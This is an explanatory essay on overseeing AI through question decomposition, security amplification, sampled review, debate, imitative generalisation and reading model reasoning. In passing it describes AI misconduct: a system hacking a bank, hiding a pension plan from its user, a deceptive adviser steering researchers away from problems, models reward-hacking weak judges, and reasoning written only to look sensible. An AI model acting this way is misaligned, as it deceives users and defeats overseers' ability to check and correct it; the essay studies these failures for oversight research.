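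A reader objected to Christiano that three identical agents can't usefully check each other. Christiano agreed, and pointed out that his definition already allows for this. An agent counts as benign only if it is benign on every input, and reliability amplification deals with the small chance of getting an agent that isn't. Security amplification is meant to handle inputs that make every copy misbehave.

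### Breaking queries down until they are safe

Christiano uses "attack" for any series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as an argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group. If ten copies read that argument, all ten become saboteurs. Security amplification tries to prevent this by splitting the input into pieces, so that no copy has to read the whole argument.

Suppose every query has a complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and let k⁰ be the complexity below which queries are too simple to break down further. Christiano calls these queries foundational. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, the group can break any query of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces with complexity below kᴬ, which are therefore safe. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. Developers could then build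 a group out of such groups, and continue until any remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

As in his search for a small core of reasoning, Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that he would pick Q at random. In base 2, a query he would pick once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Because the definition is based on random picks, people can test whether simple queries are safe. If a 20-bit attack exists, it should turn up about 95 times in 100 million random queries, so testers who find no attacks can be almost sure there are none that simple. They have a 37% chance of missing an attack of about 27 bits, which turns up once in 100 million queries on average.

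Christiano thinks a test of this size would be easy. Ten people could go through about two million queries a year, and he suspects that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as if they picked queries at random. A year's work would be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random queries. He would be surprised if the testers found an attack that worked on a careful overseer who had been told about the known dangers. If they did, he thinks the developers could probably train her to resist it.

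He also doubted other parts of the theory, including his definition of complexity. He suspected that a better analysis would require splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions connects to many different larger questions. He originally hoped that meta-execution, which hides a context behind pointers and lets people work on it in pieces, would provide the security. He later added that it clearly can't do so on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He expected that even if it did work, people would have trouble telling whether it had made the system safer.

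Christiano also considers hunches that nobody can break down, where a person has an immediate answer to a question but can't add any detail. The others can still ask her the same question with the details changed, look for reasons why her intuition might be unreliable in this case, and treat her answer as one piece of evidence. If the hunch survives these checks, he isn't sure what grounds anyone would have for calling it a vulnerability. Chloe's hunch might well survive them. She could prefer questions that rule out shops however anyone phrased the problem, and people with cold hands would still get proving baskets.

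### Can "what should I ask next?" be that simple?

The proposed test looks for queries that make someone stop cooperating. Chloe cooperated throughout, so testers could try 100 million queries without finding an attack on her, even if her rule was a poor one.

Christiano made a similar distinction in a discussion with Wei Dai about an AI that hacks a bank after its user asks it to make money, not realising that he would object. Christiano doesn't count this as incorrigible unless the AI was also trying to avoid correction. He calls it a failure of competence, and expects developers to be able to avoid such an obvious one. Likewise, security amplification is meant to keep Chloe from turning against the group, and someone else has to make sure that her advice is good.

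It may even make her advice worse, because making a query simpler tends to remove its context. Suppose people split every query into N subqueries, and M equally common queries all lead to the same subquery Q′. Christiano's random process picks a subquery half of the time, so

µ(Q′) > M·µ(Q) / 2N,

where Q is any one of the M queries. Q′ is therefore certain to be simpler than Q if M is at least 2N. If N is 16, that means at least 32 queries, and someone who sees only Q′ can't tell which of them it came from. In Christiano's terms, the subquery has to throw out about five bits of information about the original.

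Ben's question to Chloe, about how to decide what to ask first when choosing a present, easily meets this condition, since thousands of people could have sent it. Now suppose Ben had known and added that the friend had just lost everything in a fire, was about to move and often complained of cold hands. Chloe could have given much better advice, but hardly anyone else would have sent that question, so splitting it off would no longer guarantee a simpler query. (This application to steering is a reconstruction. The condition is also only a sufficient one, and a detailed question could still count as simple if people were likely to pick it for some other reason.)

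A pointer solves part of the problem. Ana could send the question "What should I ask next about [x]?", where x is a pointer to her notes. This question is short and common, and Chloe could open the notes a little at a time, but she would have to choose which part to open. If she happened to ask whether anything bad had happened to Mara lately, she would learn about the fire, but nothing in Ana's question would prompt her to ask that.

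Chloe could also add conditions to her reply. She could recommend the question that rules out the most shops, unless the friend has just lost her belongings, and let Ana check whether the exception applies. Her reply would then account for some of the context she hasn't seen, but only through exceptions she thinks of. William Saunders describes the same limit in a discussion of translation. Someone who sees a single word can list sentences in which it would be ambiguous, but she isn't allowed to know whether any of them resembles the text she is translating.

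Wei Dai thinks the loss is serious. To break down a request well, a person has to understand it, want to help, and know how to go about it. Much of this knowledge is like a translator's feel for a language, which the translator can use only on seeing a whole sentence. If the work of breaking down requests is itself broken down, nobody may see enough to use what they know. He expects the resulting overseer to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realising it.

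Christiano had already proposed that a system which loses a skill in this way could get it back from outside sources, such as human experts. Wei Dai objects that this leads back to the same choice. If the system consults outside people in large chunks, it may corrupt them and learn from the corrupted versions, but small chunks won't give it all the information it needs.

### Two harmless questions

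Christiano thinks the group could misbehave even if everyone in the tree is corrigible and every query is simple enough to be safe. In his example, someone asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. Someone then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Neither question looks dangerous, but together they can produce behaviour that nobody intended and that the user can't correct.

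The trouble comes from treating an imperfect description of what someone wants as final. Suppose Nora asks a system to look after her pension. One participant reports, correctly, that she wants as much money as possible when she is 65. Another works out which plan would achieve this. Nora tends to sell in a panic whenever prices fall, so the best plan puts her savings where she can't touch them. If she would object to this, the best plan also includes not telling her. The description left out that Nora also wanted to be able to change her mind.

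Christiano considers it a mistake to ask which behaviour is best according to a description of someone's values, even if the description is very good and the search for the best behaviour is mild. He would ask "Given that my best guess about the user's values is this, what should I do?" Someone answering that question can allow for the guess being wrong, so she has a reason to check with Nora first. The two questions are easy to confuse, and even Wei Dai and Saunders, who both knew the proposal well, misunderstood the example when they first read it. Wei Dai had assumed that a description of the user's values would include any uncertainty about them.

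An auditor who checked Nora's tree one step at a time would approve every step. The report on what she wants is true, and the plan is the best way to get it. The fault is in the decision to follow one question with the other, so the auditor would have to consider steps together to find it. A tree with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to read.

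She could limit herself to steps in the same workspace. That would be enough if one participant had asked both questions and the auditor knew what was wrong with the combination. But participants may pass the description of Nora's values through the tree as a pointer, and someone who never opens it may ask for the best plan. Christiano concludes that the people in the tree must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible. He regards that as an unsolved theoretical problem.

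Another commenter compared the proposal with an attack on ordinary software called return-oriented programming. The attacker can't add code to the program but has a little control over the order in which it runs, and can often make it do any computation by stringing together fragments of the existing code. The commenter suspects that any tree capable of answering general questions is open to something similar, and that the right input could make it do almost anything without any participant seeing anything wrong. If the comparison holds, an attacker could do this by influencing only which step comes next, without changing the steps themselves. Showing each person less makes her harder to corrupt, but it may also make it harder for the tree as a whole to notice such an input.

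## Can the last judgment be supervised in some other way?

Security amplification tries to make queries safe by breaking them down further. Designers could instead check Chloe's hunch from outside, without breaking it down. They could review a sample of such decisions afterwards or compare the work of several teams. They could also let an opponent attack the choice of questions, have people judge a written version of the rule, or read a model's reasoning as it chooses.

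### Reviewing a sample afterwards

Suppose a company's trees contain 10,000 steering decisions like Chloe's. Reviewers can't spend a day on every one, but they could do so for 300 picked at random. (This scheme and its figures are a reconstruction.) In Chloe's case, the reviewers would read Ana's whole tree, including the parts Chloe never saw. They would run it again with complaints as the first question, and perhaps ask Mara which present she'd rather have had. If they decided the rule was poor, they would rewrite the manual or retrain the model.

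Reviewing a sample restores Stuhlmüller's stronger kind of endorsement, in which people deliberate about a step, but only for the sampled decisions. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 decisions, they can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all the decisions are bad. Almost 100 of the 10,000 could still be bad.

The review also comes after Ana has bought the present, so it suits what Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call low-stakes settings, where no single failure is a catastrophe. A company can correct a rule about presents before the next birthday, but correcting a hospital's rule about kidneys comes too late for any patient the old rule harmed.

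It is unclear how good the reviewers would be. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes an audit of whether AI solutions to hard science problems used the ability that each problem was meant to test. A model might find a number by bisection (repeatedly halving the range that contains it) when the problem called for mathematical analysis. Every step of the bisection is correct, so a checker that looks for faulty steps is a poor guide to whether the model took a shortcut. Only about 42% of the solutions that such a checker flagged had actually used one.

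Auditors who looked at the choice of method disagreed about how strict to be. Two AI auditors each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, and a third flagged 46%. The auditors also tended to miss shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them. Reviewers of a tree may have the same weakness, and those are the problems people would most want the tree for.

Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss a pattern across them. In an example from Pfau and Irving, a deceptive AI advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. Suppose it gives advice 100 times, choosing each time from ten equally good options, one of which steers the researchers away from a certain problem. If it picks that option every time, a reviewer who looks at each choice separately will find nothing to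 object to. An adviser who chose at random would pick that option about ten times, so the reviewer could find the pattern by counting, but only if she knew to count the choices that steer researchers away from that problem.

A commenter on *Unexploitable search* thought that reviewers could often catch an overlooked problem by comparing two pieces of advice, because they would prefer the one that mentioned it. This works if they recognise the problem once somebody points it out.

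Pfau and Irving propose training the adviser in a game. A second model secretly picks a test for some undesirable property, and the adviser then gives its advice. The adviser wins if the advice lacks the property. Otherwise, the second model wins if it can produce advice that is about as good and lacks the property. Since the adviser doesn't know the test, it does best by spreading its choices over all the good options. A commenter objected that the second model could also test for properties that people want, which would push a well-behaved adviser into behaving badly about half the time. They preferred to penalise the adviser for departing from what a human would have done. For steering, that would make human habits, including Chloe's, the standard.

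### Comparing several teams

Ana could also give her question to three teams that never talk to each other. If they ask different questions and all recommend a proving basket, the recommendation probably doesn't depend much on which question a team asks first. If one of them recommends gloves, Ana learns that it does. Nobody has explained the hunch behind a first question, but Ana now has some evidence about it beyond the fact that it seems reasonable, and verifying a step requires that kind of evidence.

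The teams' questions may be more useful than their answers. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method could estimate how many relevant questions both teams have missed, though this use of it is a reconstruction. Suppose one team lists 20 relevant questions, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's questions. If it has also found half of all the relevant questions, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing.

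This estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently. If they have similar habits, 14 questions might be on both lists. The estimated total would then be about 21, the number they have already found, and Ana would conclude that almost nothing was missing, even if both teams had overlooked the same questions.

AI systems share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong according to the benchmark. The median verdict of three language models was wrong in the same way in 82 of them. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark, since accurate judges would also all disagree with a wrong label. No panel in the study was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

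People may gain more from working in groups than language models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels judge debates between two AI systems. With a weighted vote, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining verdicts significantly improved panels of language models, however many judges they had. When similar judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often. These panels judged answers and didn't choose questions, but the result is a reason to collect each team's questions before the teams talk.

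Comparing teams requires a full tree for each team. Someone must also choose teams that differ in the right ways and decide what to do when the teams disagree.

### An opponent who can raise the missing question

In debate, each side is responsible for finding what the other left out. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of two models that each propose a travel destination and criticise the other's proposal.

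Harth describes debate as HCH plus an oracle that tells every participant the best way to split her question. The debaters are supposed to understand the problem already, so no person has to discover the right questions in an hour. To show how little the judge then has to know, Harth splits his proof about the operator T on seven-dimensional space into seven claims, one of which is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. If the debaters disagree about that claim, the judge needs only school algebra. Harth put the chance that debate avoids any fundamental obstacle at about 80%, though he thought about 60% was fairer for an idealised version.

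Debate could catch Ana's mistake about the proving basket. One debater presents the five favourable facts, and the other brings up Mara's full cupboards. Early rules made this difficult because the opponent had to dispute one of the claims, and all five were true. Barnes, Paul Christiano and their collaborators therefore added a question to each round, asking which side's answer is better given the round's questions and answers. The opponent can dispute that comparison by bringing up the cupboards.

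This supports the weakest part of Harth's induction, the judgment that the sub-answers are enough to settle the question. But the opponent has to know about the cupboards, and the judge has to see why they matter. Two copies of one model may both overlook them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, also point out that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

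### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a more serious problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether an enormous number has any factors. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it has some without showing what they are. Alice, the dishonest debater, says it has none. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factors.

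Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. He would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it is almost certainly true, and she wins. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so questioning her won't help.

A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but Alice can use a general recipe to make others like it. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies her answer. Since her answer is wrong, exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. She can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that it holds.

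A dishonest argument with a flaw that is hard to find can look the same as an honest one. The honest argument may also be long, with many steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a hard-to-find flaw for every problem they studied.

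An expert might sense that something was wrong. Barnes gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain way of setting one up will make it messy. This is a steering hunch like Chloe's, and the expert can't justify it to a judge who hasn't solved those problems. Trees of questions have the same difficulty. A split may include questions that the model can't answer, and Barnes says people can't always tell the resulting tree from a good one without opening all of it.

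Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is small enough to check fully or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such argument.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Each round goes as follows:

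1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim is the subject of the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. Alice scores when she correctly predicts the direction of an error, either an inconsistency between Bob's estimates in two successive rounds or a difference between his last estimate and the human's judgment. Later rounds are worth more points.

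Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 ranges contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 99.9% chance of containing none, while maintaining that one of them must contain a factor. Alice could expose him by picking the range where his estimate is badly wrong, but she doesn't know which one it is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness, meaning that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than she has can keep her from gaining on average. They also prove completeness, meaning that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable way to split the problem.

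A split is ρ-stable if changing each sub-answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Then ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100. The protocol may reject a correct argument of that kind, so it gives up some completeness to protect soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for less exact ones.

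The result has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who are now coauthors of the paper found and fixed the error. One reader admired the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that break questions into parts.

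### The sensitive debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes several of these limits. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate next.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob checks papers picked at random from those she counted, so each pick has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of being one that she wrongly counted. After 16 picks, the chance that he has found none is at most about 1%.

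If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can overturn the majority by showing that one of the 50 doesn't, but he might have to check them all to find it. Li and colleagues let him object that no one should rely on such a narrow margin when the judgments are imprecise.

In a debate with d levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that minimum is one in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would almost certainly expose Alice. A full five-level tree with 99 papers or subclaims at each point would have about 9.5 billion endpoints. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

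This guarantee is of limited help with Chloe's rule, because it requires a rule for combining sub-answers that everyone accepts at the start and that gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-answers are right. Ana's reasoning didn't meet that requirement, since her five facts were correct but her conclusion was wrong.

Suppose the parties agree that iron supplements work if most published trials support them. Bob can catch Alice if she misreports a trial. But if researchers tend not to publish disappointing trials, every sub-answer can be right, and both players can follow the rules perfectly and reach the wrong conclusion. Somebody had to decide that published trials were enough. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify a split, and that the rule can reject one that is hard to verify. This gives people a fixed rule to examine before the debate, but the debate won't examine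 it for them. (The application to steering is an inference from their definitions.)

### Debate in experiments

People seem to learn from debates. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

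Language models had mixed results as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) hypothesizes that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With debate, in which a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. That closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers.

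The critic also learned to exploit the judge in early runs without a word limit, where it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues warn that they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. This matters for steering because some missing questions take longer to explain than others. A critic can say "you never asked about the cupboards" in six words, but it might need pages to explain why a city's transport planners should have asked about remote work.

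In both experiments, the debaters argued about answers to questions the researchers had chosen. The results are evidence that an opponent can expose bad arguments, but they don't measure how often an opponent notices that a whole line of inquiry is missing.

### Writing the hunch down

Debate works best for conclusions that someone can reach step by step. Barnes thought debate would probably be much worse at supervising what people and models learn from patterns in examples, such as the physicist's sense that a method will get messy. In 2020, Christiano proposed supervising this kind of knowledge with a method he called learning the prior, which Barnes later called imitative generalisation.

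The method begins with examples whose answers are known. Instead of training a network to predict the answers directly, the developers search for a text, z, that would help people predict them. People judge how plausible z is before they look at the examples, and how probable it makes each known answer. The search looks for the z with the highest

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its answer, and both probabilities are people's judgments. People then use z to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate them. Since they can judge as many new cases as the developers want, the developers can test the model on the kind of case it will actually face.

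For steering, z might be a guide to choosing a first question, and the examples might be past birthdays. (This application and its figures are a reconstruction.) Suppose guide A is to ask what the friend needs, and people give it a prior probability of one in 100. Guide B is a strange rule based on the friend's initials, and they give it one in a million. Each known result has a probability of 0.7 under guide A and 0.9 under guide B. Guide A is still favored by about 66 to 1 after 20 birthdays, but guide B is favored by about 2.3 to 1 after 40.

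An ordinary network might learn guide B's rule after a few birthdays without anyone knowing. Here the rule is written down, so people can read it and object, and it takes a lot of evidence to overcome their objections. This comes closest to restoring safety by construction, because people have judged the merits of the rule for choosing the question.

But the result depends on the prior. If people had given guide B a prior of one in 10,000, it would have been ahead after 20 birthdays. They have no better source for such numbers than their sense of what is plausible. They also consider only the texts that the search finds. For a serious problem, z might be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano expected people to need amplification or debate to work with it, and someone would then have to decide which parts of z to ask about.

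### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. This could fill a gap in Ought's transcripts, which show the question a participant asked but not the ones she considered and dropped. If a model considered asking about Mara's cupboards but didn't, its reasoning might show this, and a reader could then ask why.

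That works only if the written reasoning reflects what drove the choice. A model might choose a question immediately and write the reasons afterwards, as people do when they explain a hunch. Training can make this worse. If developers reward reasoning that looks sensible, a model may learn to produce it without changing how it chooses.

A new model's reasoning may also be harder to read than the previous model's, so a developer who relies on reading it has to retest that method with each new model.

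Reading the reasoning would be a separate check from debate as Kenton and colleagues ran it. Their debaters also reasoned before they argued, but neither the judge nor the other debater saw that reasoning.

Tools that inspect the inside of a network don't depend on what the model writes. If such a tool showed that a model had registered the full cupboards but asked nothing about them, a reader could assume the worst about its silence, as Milgrom's buyers do when a seller is silent. Researchers can identify some of what a network represents, but they can't yet list everything that influenced a particular choice. Someone also has to decide what to look for, and if another model does the inspecting, its own learned prior determines what it flags as suspicious.

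### What each check costs and leaves to trust

| Check | Main cost | What it can catch | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a sample | A large budget for each decision reviewed | Bad habits that recur often | The reviewers' judgment, and the decisions outside the sample |
| Comparing teams | One full tree per team | Questions that only some teams overlook | That the teams have different blind spots |
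| Debate | Two capable debaters, a judge and possibly thousands of debates | Omissions that the opponent knows about and can explain | The rule for combining answers, and the judge |
| Writing the prior down | A search over texts and many human judgments | Rules that sound wrong or fit past cases badly | People's sense of what is plausible |
| Reading the reasoning | Little per decision, if another model reads it | Options that the model considered and dropped | That the reasoning or the tool shows what drove the choice |

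Given the costs, a company could first have a model read the reasoning behind all 10,000 decisions and send the suspicious ones to the reviewers. The company should still pick some of the reviewers' cases at random, because the model will miss problems in any reasoning it classifies as normal.

Suppose nobody in Ana's tree ever wonders whether Mara needs anything. Reviewers would discover the omission if they asked Mara. A second team would discover it if its members had a different hunch from Chloe's, and a debate opponent would if it had read the messages about cold hands. A person who read the rule in a guide might object that it ignores what the friend needs. The model's reasoning wouldn't mention Mara's needs, because the question never came up.
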